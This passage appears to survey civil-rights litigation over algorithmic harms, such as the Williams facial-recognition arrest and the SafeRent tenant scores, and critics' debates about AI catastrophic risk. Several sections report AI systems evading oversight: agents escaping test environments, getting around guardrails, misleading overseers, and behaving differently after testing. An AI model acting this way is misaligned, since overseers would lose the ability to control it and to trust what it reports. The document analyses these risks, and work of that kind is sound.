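Williams sued in April 2021, with lawyers from the ACLU and the University of Michigan. His main claim was that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by arresting him without probable cause, not disparate impact. He added a claim under Michigan's civil-rights law because face recognition misidentifies Black people more often, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The 2018 audit "Gender Shades" had found a similar pattern in software that guesses gender, which is a different task from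 matching faces.

Detroit settled the case in June 2024 without admitting liability. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000. Police may no longer hold a lineup based on a face match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup. They have to record the quality of the picture and give the search records to prosecutors if charges are filed. The city also had to audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition software to get a warrant. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

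Detroit's 2019 policy already said that a facial-recognition match was only a lead, yet in February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The settlement has had more effect. BridgeDetroit reports that police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, which was 91% fewer than in 2023. All nine were for Black males, and only one produced a lead. The police have completed the audit, but a spokesperson could not immediately summarize the findings. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer on the case, told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero.

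### Louis v. SafeRent

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. The management company rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and told her it did not accept appeals. Louis had references from landlords showing that she had paid her rent for years.

Louis and another Black applicant sued in 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. They argued that the score counted credit history and unrelated debts but not the voucher, which pays much of the rent directly to the landlord. Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to have low credit scores and to use vouchers, so a formula that doesn't use race could still disadvantage them. SafeRent said that landlords made the final decision, much as Workday says employers do. A judge let the case proceed in 2023.

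SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. For five years the company may not issue its score for applicants who use vouchers, and any replacement score must pass review by an outside expert the plaintiffs accept. SafeRent denied wrongdoing. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory, so other tenants can use the case as a practical example but not as legal precedent.

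### What a lawsuit needs

Each of these cases involves an identifiable person, a system already in use and an effect that someone can document. Williams spent a night in a cell, and Louis was denied an apartment. Mobley's lawyers also have to show an effect on a whole group.

None of them has to prove anything about whether AI is intelligent or could escape human control. Louis would have had the same complaint if SafeRent's score had been a simple sum. The cases also don't depend on claim 3, that AI's abilities are oversold. In court, a vendor even has reason to play down its product. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, while the plaintiffs argue that its software strongly influences who gets a job.

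Federal courts generally hear only people who have suffered an injury or face an imminent one, so nobody can sue today over a machine that might take control in ten years. Even a lawyer who rejects claim 4 and thinks loss of control is a realistic danger would leave the subject out of a complaint, but could still raise it when lobbying Congress or publishing a report.

### The 2025 executive order

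On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The order covered both the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

The order argued that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to get equal numbers. That can happen, as when New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed. But the law does not require equal numbers, and an employer may keep a test with unequal results if it is relevant to the job and no fairer test would serve the same purpose.

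A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so Mobley's lawsuit continued, but the order deprived plaintiffs of federal support. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, and the Justice Department had backed Louis in 2023. By the end of September 2025, the EEOC was closing complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, whereas private plaintiffs usually have to get past a motion to dismiss first. Applicants who don't know that software screened them may never reach that stage.

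AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief supporting the disparate-impact doctrine in Mobley's case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In her March ruling, Lin still found the EEOC's longstanding view of the age law persuasive, although the agency had largely abandoned disparate-impact cases by then.

The effect is greater where individuals cannot sue. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including many schools, hospitals and police departments. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government can enforce disparate-impact rules under that law, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules. If a hospital's software ranks a patient unfairly, there may now be no one who will bring a federal disparate-impact claim.

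### What the organizations say about AI safety

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 groups, published an "Innovation Framework" in 2025 that calls on companies to build civil-rights protections into AI from the start and to treat AI as a tool rather than a solution in itself. It also calls for safe AI, meaning AI that is safe for everyone, especially marginalized communities. This is close to claim 1, that present harms come first, though the framework does not compare those harms with extinction.

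The Legal Defense Fund, which Thurgood Marshall founded in 1940 as the legal arm of the NAACP, has worked on the details of particular systems. In 2020 an advocacy group found that Upstart, an online lender that uses AI, would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, about $3,500 more over five years than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. The Legal Defense Fund, the advocacy group and Upstart agreed to let a civil-rights law firm examine the lending model. The firm looked for versions that would approve more Black applicants and predict repayment almost as accurately. When it issued its final report in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up, which is the last question in a disparate-impact case and remains unsettled for AI.

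The ACLU also works on national security, which brings it closer to the subjects that worry safety researchers. When the Biden administration issued a policy on military and intelligence uses of AI in October 2024, the ACLU objected that the policy left agencies to police themselves. It wanted independent oversight of systems that could put people on watchlists or under surveillance. It worried about what officials would do with AI under their control, which fits claim 2, that the root cause is power.

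The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published a report on generative AI, "Generating Harms", in May 2023, two months after the letter calling for a pause in AI training. It covers fraud, harassment, privacy, labor, climate and market power, but has no chapter on loss of control. Yet in 2018 EPIC had helped draft the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which require an institution to shut down an AI system if people can no longer control it. EPIC evidently considered loss of control a real enough possibility to need a rule, which is hard to reconcile with claim 4.

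Marc Rotenberg, who had led EPIC for many years, founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). He signed the pause letter in March 2023 while president of the center. About a week later, CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to investigate OpenAI and halt new commercial releases of its GPT models.

The complaint argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. It cited OpenAI's own account of the model's dangers as evidence that the company knew about them when it released the product. That July, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI that covered data security and false statements about real people.

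CAIDP wanted much the same result as the pause letter but had to seek it under consumer law, so it relied mainly on ordinary harms, as EPIC and the Legal Defense Fund do. Its position is incompatible with claim 4 and hard to reconcile with claim 5, that extinction talk distracts from present harms, since CAIDP pursued both concerns within days of each other. Claims 6 and 7, about who profits from warnings of extinction and which philosophy inspired them, do not appear in its complaint or in the three lawsuits.

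### Speech and published models

Civil-rights lawyers mostly want the government to protect people from discrimination, while civil-liberties lawyers mostly want to limit the government's power over people. The ACLU does both kinds of work. It represented Williams against the police, and it has opposed some state laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. It argues that the First Amendment protects a good deal of false and offensive political speech, and that existing laws against fraud and defamation can handle much of the rest.

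Civil-rights groups are often more willing to seek penalties for deceptive speech because they see whom it targets. In 2020 two conservative activists sent recorded calls to thousands of voters, many in Black neighborhoods, falsely warning that voting by mail would expose them to debt collectors and the police. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law sued under the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act, and won. A cloned voice would make such calls more convincing, but the same laws would apply.

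The disagreement with AI safety advocates is sharper over models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download. Many safety advocates want the government to be able to stop the release of the most dangerous ones, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Digital-rights lawyers remember that the government once treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, represented the mathematician Daniel Bernstein when he challenged those rules in the 1990s, and persuaded a federal judge that computer code is speech. In 2024 another such group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, joined the software organization Mozilla in urging the Commerce Department to protect openness in AI.

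Published weights matter less to a disparate-impact case, because an employer is liable for a discriminatory screening tool whether it bought or downloaded the model. But published weights could make lawsuits harder to organize. Mobley can try to bring one case against Workday because hundreds of employers use its software. If each had built its own tool from a free model, he would probably have to sue them one at a time.

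## Critics who accept part of the case for catastrophic risk

Some critics of AI safety think AI could contribute to mass death or the collapse of society. They include a philosopher, four researchers at an AI company, a former aviation safety engineer, a former head of the White House science office and several writers for a socialist magazine. They disagree with many AI safety researchers about how a catastrophe would happen or whom to blame for it, and with each other about both.

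### Harms that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways that AI could end civilization. In the "decisive" version, which safety researchers have usually had in mind, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories and power plants to make more, and it stops people from switching it off because it would then make fewer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, includes suddenness in his definition of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which rules out a series of events that are disastrous only in total.

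In the "accumulative" version, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock that it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse, though no single system could end civilization. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes this process using systems analysis, which researchers also use to study financial crises and power failures. First, something goes wrong in one place, such as an error in a trading program, and spreads as other programs react. Feedback can then make things worse, as when a government spies on its citizens, the citizens resist, and the government responds with more spying. Eventually the strain passes a threshold, and a small push has an abrupt effect, as when glass under growing pressure shatters.

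Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals use hijacked, badly secured household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People who no longer trust official information riot, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

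Engineers can normally restore power after a blackout, but in this scenario the blackout comes last, after earlier harms have removed much of what a country needs to recover. Kasirzadeh therefore rejects the usual separation of social risks from existential ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, separated them on CNN in 2023, saying that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's and that hers were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative version is right, the harms that Gebru studies could help cause an existential catastrophe.

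Kasirzadeh wants governments to prepare for both a sudden AI takeover and accumulating harms. They would need international monitoring of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, to guard against a takeover. Guarding against accumulating harms would require many regulators, each watching one part of society and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

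One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies are far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from COVID-19, partly because the same connections made it possible to share data and ship vaccines. The example shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is little evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that humanity survives. This reading is much easier to defend.

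A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the interactions are complex and says researchers should therefore build simulations and look for early warning signs. Until they do, the accumulative version explains how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

Critics who reject existential risk altogether start from much the same harms. An essay in Scientific American names wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threat of AI, rather than its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". From that point of view, Kasirzadeh gives the idea of extinction too much credit. Another worry is moral, since a theory that values civil rights because they prevent collapse may neglect injuries that don't contribute to it. Detroit's arrest of Robert Williams, for example, was wrong whether or not it weakened American democracy.

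Safety researchers can object that the scenario leaves out their worst case. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, nobody tries to stop the engineers who repair the grid, but a superintelligent system might. A society could solve every problem in the scenario and still build a machine it could not switch off. Kasirzadeh's own call for international controls answers this objection, but anyone who cites the accumulative version as a reason to drop such controls cannot answer it.

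### Giving up control to software

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with three others, has since made an argument about loss of control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), she and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sort AI agents into five levels by how much the model controls. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through several steps with little supervision. The examples below show how each level might handle a company's email.

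| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | It summarizes a message for an employee |
| Router | Which of two or more fixed paths the program takes | It sends a message to sales or to support |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | It picks the calendar tool and fills in a date |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | It reads, checks the calendar, replies and follows up |
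| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | It writes its own program to search every mailbox |

At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block an agent from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the model can create functions that its developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and fairness, and asked how more autonomy affects each. For some, such as efficiency, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For safety, security and privacy, they concluded that the risks grow as people give up control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they oppose building fully autonomous agents. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), published a few months later, states the same conclusion in its title.

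This argument contradicts claim 4, that loss of control is not a realistic danger. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's steps may each look safe but together cause harm, and that an agent might design a process that gets around a guardrail. They compare the first problem to the paperclip example. They also reject part of the usual safety argument, since they doubt that software has beliefs or intentions and their own argument does not require superintelligence. They want people to keep some control over general AI if anyone builds it, but they do not call for a ban.

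Their main historical example is a nuclear false alarm. In 1980 American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The example is good evidence for keeping people in charge who have an independent source of information. It is weaker evidence for drawing the line at the fifth level, because the 1980 computers only gave people false information and did not write code.

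The line is hard to draw. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level. A ban based on the table would cover coding tools that programmers now use every day, often inside a closed environment, while a ban based on the introduction might not. The levels also measure only what a system may do, not what it has access to, so a fourth-level agent with access to a bank account could cause more damage than a fifth-level agent on a sealed computer.

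After AI agents got out of test environments at several companies in 2026, some people cited this as a reason to take loss of control more seriously. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, instead blamed the companies in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, saying they had told their models to carry out cyberattacks and had run them in an insecure environment. She argued that calling the software autonomous shifts the blame from the company to the machine.

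Mitchell and colleagues can answer this objection, because in their scheme developers grant a system its autonomy. A company that lets a model write and run code without restriction is responsible for that choice. The objection from safety researchers is harder to answer, because keeping a person in control does not help much if a capable system can mislead that person, and an agent could do so without writing any code.

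### Unreliable AI in war

Khlaaf worked on the safety of defense and aviation systems before she joined OpenAI, where she helped write its first safety framework. Her main complaint is that AI developers have abandoned what older industries learned. She and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, make this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of risk. Starr thought experts should estimate a danger and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of the routine risks people already take. Engineers turn such limits into targets for particular equipment. Under one common standard, the strictest grade of safety equipment may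 fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times that people need it, and the loosest grade no more than once in ten.

Khlaaf puts the accuracy of the AI in military use at 30% to 60%, so it is wrong at least 40% of the time. The industrial standard is only a rough comparison, because it covers emergency equipment and not software that recommends targets, but the gap is very large.

Connecting several programs makes errors more likely. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026), a visual project made with a group that tracks civilian casualties, breaks down the steps from gathering data to a strike. Each program relies on the one before. If five programs are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all five will be right only about 59% of the time.

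Officers say a person always makes the final decision. Khlaaf doubts this helps much, because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially under pressure. She described a case from Gaza in which a language model apparently confused the Arabic for "payment" with "payload" and put people on a target list. Someone caught that error. Khlaaf said it was still unclear whether AI contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. She considers this uncertainty part of the problem, because it is hard to trace why a language model recommended something.

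AI Now accepts that AI could kill large numbers of people and that commanders could lose control of the systems they use, but it rejects the existential risk that AI companies describe. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies use a supposed arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify putting untested AI into weapons quickly. They also complain that companies promise their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. This goes further than claim 5, the distraction claim, because in their account talk of extinction helps cause the kind of catastrophe AI Now fears.

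Several events and warnings in 2026 have supported the concern about nuclear war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, discusses a CNN report that an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The U.S. military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle thinks the incident could have ended in human extinction, yet calls the technology industry's own doomsday scenarios imaginary. A person can therefore hold claim 4 and still believe that AI might lead to human extinction.

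Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that in a crisis AI could flood leaders with information, speed up each side's reactions and make ordinary mistakes of judgment worse. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that the government is modernizing them. AI could help check a warning, but it could also produce a false one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear danger, says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is entering nuclear systems before anyone has built the safeguards. It wants every nuclear-armed country to review its protections against accidental or unauthorized use.

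Critics who would refuse AI altogether, like Dan McQuillan, have reason to find AI Now's argument too mild. Khlaaf and Myers West write about protecting American national security and ask for weapons that meet established standards. If a company built targeting software that met those standards, this argument would not rule out its use, and AI Now would need its other objections, such as those about corporate power.

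Safety researchers would say the argument covers only AI that works badly. They are at least as worried about a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal, or one that behaves well in tests and differently afterward, which a failure rate measured in tests would not reveal. Khlaaf replies that AI "only does what we tell it to do", but adds that people may describe the task imprecisely. That is close to what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls an accident, harm that the designers did not intend. Khlaaf and the safety researchers may disagree more about whether to call such a system autonomous than about how things go wrong.

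Khlaaf also objects to letting AI companies judge their own products. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon Contracts Reveal* quotes contracts under which AI companies were to give the Defense Department forecasts of the risks of future models. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments, as do many safety researchers.

### What safety should include

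Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, accept that advanced AI has potential dangers but object to a narrow meaning of safety. When they published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in 2023, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, and large companies were paying for safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their current products. Lazar and Nelson deny that technical research alone can limit the dangers, and call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it.

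A technical study of the Uber crash in Arizona would examine why the software failed, while a sociotechnical study would also examine why nobody made sure that the operator was watching the road. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long taken the sociotechnical approach.

In November 2023 Lazar helped run a workshop at Stanford that brought together researchers on safety and researchers on fairness and accountability. According to Stanford HAI (2024), he told them the best hope for setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with equally strong work of other kinds.

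A wide meaning of safety carries risks for both sides. The risk for fairness researchers is that a company could spend its whole safety budget on loss of control and still claim to be working on "safety" in the sense that includes discrimination. The risk for safety researchers is that an institute with a wide mandate could neglect the worst case, because everyday harms produce more complaints. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favor a wide meaning, think it conflicts with both the field's focus on catastrophe and its habit of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West, however, more or less want AI safety to be a branch of safety engineering.

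In Britain the narrower meaning of AI safety has become more influential. The taskforce that Lazar and Nelson wrote about is now the AI Security Institute. The journalist Leigh Phillips reports that it has moved from ethical concerns toward cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who write about the ethics of technology, argue in a 2023 article that nobody has to choose between short-term and long-term risks. They recommend the methods companies use to manage risk, in which a manager places each risk on a grid by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Bias in AI is almost certain to occur but would do less damage than extinction, while a runaway AI is unlikely but would do the most damage possible. The manager can accept each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it.

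Sætra and Danaher accept that extinction is a possible outcome worth planning for, but reject any demand that it should take attention from immediate harms. They compare the two concerns to those within a chemical company, where one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business can survive in the long run. A competent company deals with both, and lawmakers could likewise act against discrimination now and take proportionate steps against a runaway AI.

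The word "proportionate" is hard to apply here. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kall all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8 million lives, which would outrank almost any everyday harm. The grid has no rule for whether to multiply probability by deaths in this way. People also disagree about where extinction belongs on it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10%, which most managers would not class as "unlikely". And a company that accepts a risk can usually learn from the result, which is not possible with extinction.

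Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics would refuse to put extinction on the grid. Emily Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Critics who see discussing extinction as a political act think that including it already grants too much. Sætra and Danaher therefore ask both sides to consider how large a risk is separately from who benefits when people discuss it.

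### Blaming the companies

Some writers on the left accept the danger and treat it as another reason to oppose the AI industry. Garrison Lovely wrote a cover story on the subject for the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2024. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, he describes the "vitriolic debate" between people who fear extinction and people who oppose existing harms. He thinks this debate obscures a more important division between those who want AI to be more profitable and those who want it to be more human. Friends on the left had told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, since it too pursues a goal regardless of what people need, but he did not find this reassuring.

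He returned to the subject two years later in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). He counts both extreme disruption of the labor market and dangers to security as existential risks, a wider use of the term than Ord's. His remedy is to confront the industry's concentrated power.

Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, also published in Jacobin, answers readers who dismiss such warnings as criti-hype, meaning criticism that feeds the hype. Phillips agrees that technology companies have oversold products and that people have predicted many disasters that never came, from the Y2K bug to black holes made by a particle collider. But Phillips argues that the lesson of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is that wolves exist and that false alarms make people slow to react, and that a warning isn't false just because a company might gain from it.

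Phillips also points out that many of the people raising concerns don't work for AI companies. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has warned about the danger to banking systems. Phillips argues that one doesn't have to think extinction likely to conclude that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the skeptics admit. A caption in Jacobin describes the task as a "pincer movement" of labor power and state regulation, and warns against treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" or blue-collar workers as class traitors. The warning is a reply to activists who blame electricians for building data centers.

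Phillips accepts more of the case for catastrophic risk than Lazar and Nelson do. Phillips's essay opens with the plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI, and presents it as a response to a real danger. But Phillips rejects the choice between believing the industry's promises and ignoring its warnings.

Jacobin published the opposing view. A day before Phillips's essay, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that people in the industry who warn of extinction are really saying their work is important enough to deserve enormous investment. A week after it, Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that there is no need to wait for a catastrophe, because the damage is visible now. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect,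 calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

Seymour's argument applies to executives who are raising money. It has less force against Bailey, who is not selling AI, or against Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and said that people there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. They could still be wrong. Nathan Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, asked how exactly AI would kill everyone, and Phillips's point that AI can be very dangerous without causing extinction does not answer him. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, published in Robinson's magazine, takes a similar position to Phillips. It says that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it will wipe out humanity, and asks why private companies should have such power.

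Other writers direct the complaint at the left. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, says that the left as a movement has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and has ceded the debate to the right. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* criticizes both enthusiasts and "debunkers", who see AI as pure hype. Lovely and Phillips are exceptions, but two writers in one magazine are too few to refute Kagan-Kans's claim about the movement.

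Safety researchers object that the companies are only part of the problem. A government or worker-owned laboratory could also build a system it cannot control, and countries can race each other even where nobody makes a profit. Lovely's division between profitable and human AI doesn't settle how to make a very capable system do what people intend. But a firm that would lose its market by waiting has a strong reason to release a system too early. Weakening that pressure would give safety researchers more time, even if it solved none of their technical problems.

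### How they stand on the seven claims

Claim 2, that the root cause is power, has the widest support among these critics. Lovely and AI Now state it most directly. Kasirzadeh lists both concentrated wealth and technical failures among the causes of collapse. Mitchell and colleagues write mostly about how much control developers give away.

Critics' views on claim 4 depend on what "loss of control" means. Mitchell and colleagues deny the claim, but Kasirzadeh treats a takeover by superintelligence as a danger that governments should prepare for. Khlaaf and Biddle reject the idea of a machine with intentions of its own, but both worry about people acting on a computer's mistakes. In Biddle's example, this almost led to a war. Sætra and Danaher think a runaway AI is unlikely but possible.

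Khlaaf and Myers West accept claim 6, that extinction talk serves AI companies, while Phillips thinks the claim proves little. None of these critics' arguments depends on claim 7, that the ideas behind AI safety discredit it. Kasirzadeh mentions longtermism and effective altruism in a footnote as one reason the two communities drifted apart, but does not use them as evidence against existential risk.

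AI Now treats claim 3, that AI's abilities are oversold, as a reason to worry more about catastrophe, though it is usually used as a reason to worry less. AI Now's reasoning is that a commander who believes the sales pitch is more likely to trust a wrong answer. Marcetic makes the same connection in Jacobin, where the caption to his article says that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care.

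## Whether AI is oversold and whether extinction talk distracts

Many of the critics complain about hype but disagree about what the companies are overselling. Some think that most AI products fail. Others think that the products can be very good but that companies exaggerate how quickly they will change the world. This dispute concerns claim 3, that AI's abilities are oversold. It also affects claim 5, that extinction talk distracts from present harms, because warnings about a machine waste much more of people's attention if nobody can build it.

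### Products that fail

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that researchers and lawmakers debate whether an AI system is ethical without first asking whether it works. It draws on cases such as MIDAS, Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud, which wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In another case, New York's transit agency went ahead with a facial-recognition pilot that had a reported error rate of 100%.

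Raji and Kumar wrote the paper with Aaron Horowitz of the ACLU and Andrew Selbst, who had also co-written the paper on the five "traps" of fairness research. They took a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. Some of the systems attempted the impossible, such as recognizing criminals by their faces. Others had design mistakes, lacked safety features, broke down in conditions their developers had not expected, or did less than the seller had promised.

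The 283 cases show that AI products fail in many ways and that the failures can ruin people. That is enough to support the paper's main recommendation, that sellers should have to prove a product works. The cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the database collects controversies and nobody records the systems that work without causing one.

Raji and colleagues also criticize other critics. Auditors of hiring software usually check whether it satisfies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. A program that chose applicants by coin toss would normally pass such an audit, since it would select every group at about the same rate.

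Raji and colleagues make a similar objection to AI safety. Safety researchers fear that a system will pursue a badly chosen goal, but Raji and colleagues object that this assumes companies can build systems that achieve whatever goal they set. They therefore called the fear of losing control "extremely premature". That comes closer to claim 4, that loss of control is not a realistic danger, than most fairness research does. But they wrote this in 2022, and calling a fear premature leaves open whether it could be justified later.

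### The field as a con

Raji and colleagues judge products one at a time and could find that a particular product works. In "The AI Con" (2025), Bender and Hanna go further and attack the whole category. In a passage that Kagan-Kans quotes, they call artificial intelligence a con that someone is selling "to line someone's pockets".

Bender's view of language models rests on the argument in "Stochastic Parrots" that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning. She thinks this holds "in principle", so, as Kagan-Kans points out, no improvement in the systems could refute it. That makes the argument a poor guide to what they can do. Electronic calculators, for example, replaced people hired to do sums in offices without understanding anything about numbers.

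Bender accepts that some machine learning is useful when it has a well-defined task, such as spell-checking. She and Hanna predict that AI will not replace most people's jobs but will make them "a lot shittier". That prediction is about employers using bad software, and it doesn't depend on the philosophy of meaning.

### Powerful but slow

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote about products that do not work in their 2024 book "AI Snake Oil", but they have taken a different position since 2025. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They object to both hopeful and fearful predictions that treat AI as a separate species with a will of its own, and they consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent.

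Their main argument is that a better model speeds up only the first step in AI's spread through society. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the announcement of a talk at Harvard, Narayanan distinguishes AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications. In Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, large language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product based on them, and people who make their own simple apps are early adopters. Society then has to adapt. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to connect it to patient records, test it and train the staff.

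If change is slow, people have time to notice problems and correct them. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI governance, says Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need new institutions if AI is exceptional.

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their case as AI has improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research group that will study that possibility, among others. They call advanced AI "transformative" and say that existing institutions need serious reform. They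 want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They treat alignment as only one of several defenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies exaggerate the speed of change more than the power of the technology, which conflicts with claim 3 as Bender and Hanna understand it. Their position resembles claim 4 but is milder. They expect people to keep control and have said what would change their minds.

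Some critics dislike the label "normal technology" itself. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, gave a talk in November called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). People who want schools to reject chatbots have reason to be wary of the word "normal", because it sounds like everybody will eventually accept the technology.

### Fake, and yet a threat to jobs

In February 2026 Kagan-Kans accused the left of holding contradictory beliefs about AI. He collected passages from four left-wing magazines that describe chatbots as machines for predicting or rearranging words. The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", but also says that bosses are "mass-firing productive workers and replacing them with janky AI". Kagan-Kans calls this combination "practically Cubist", because management is supposedly filling people's jobs with something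 that isn't real and can't do them.

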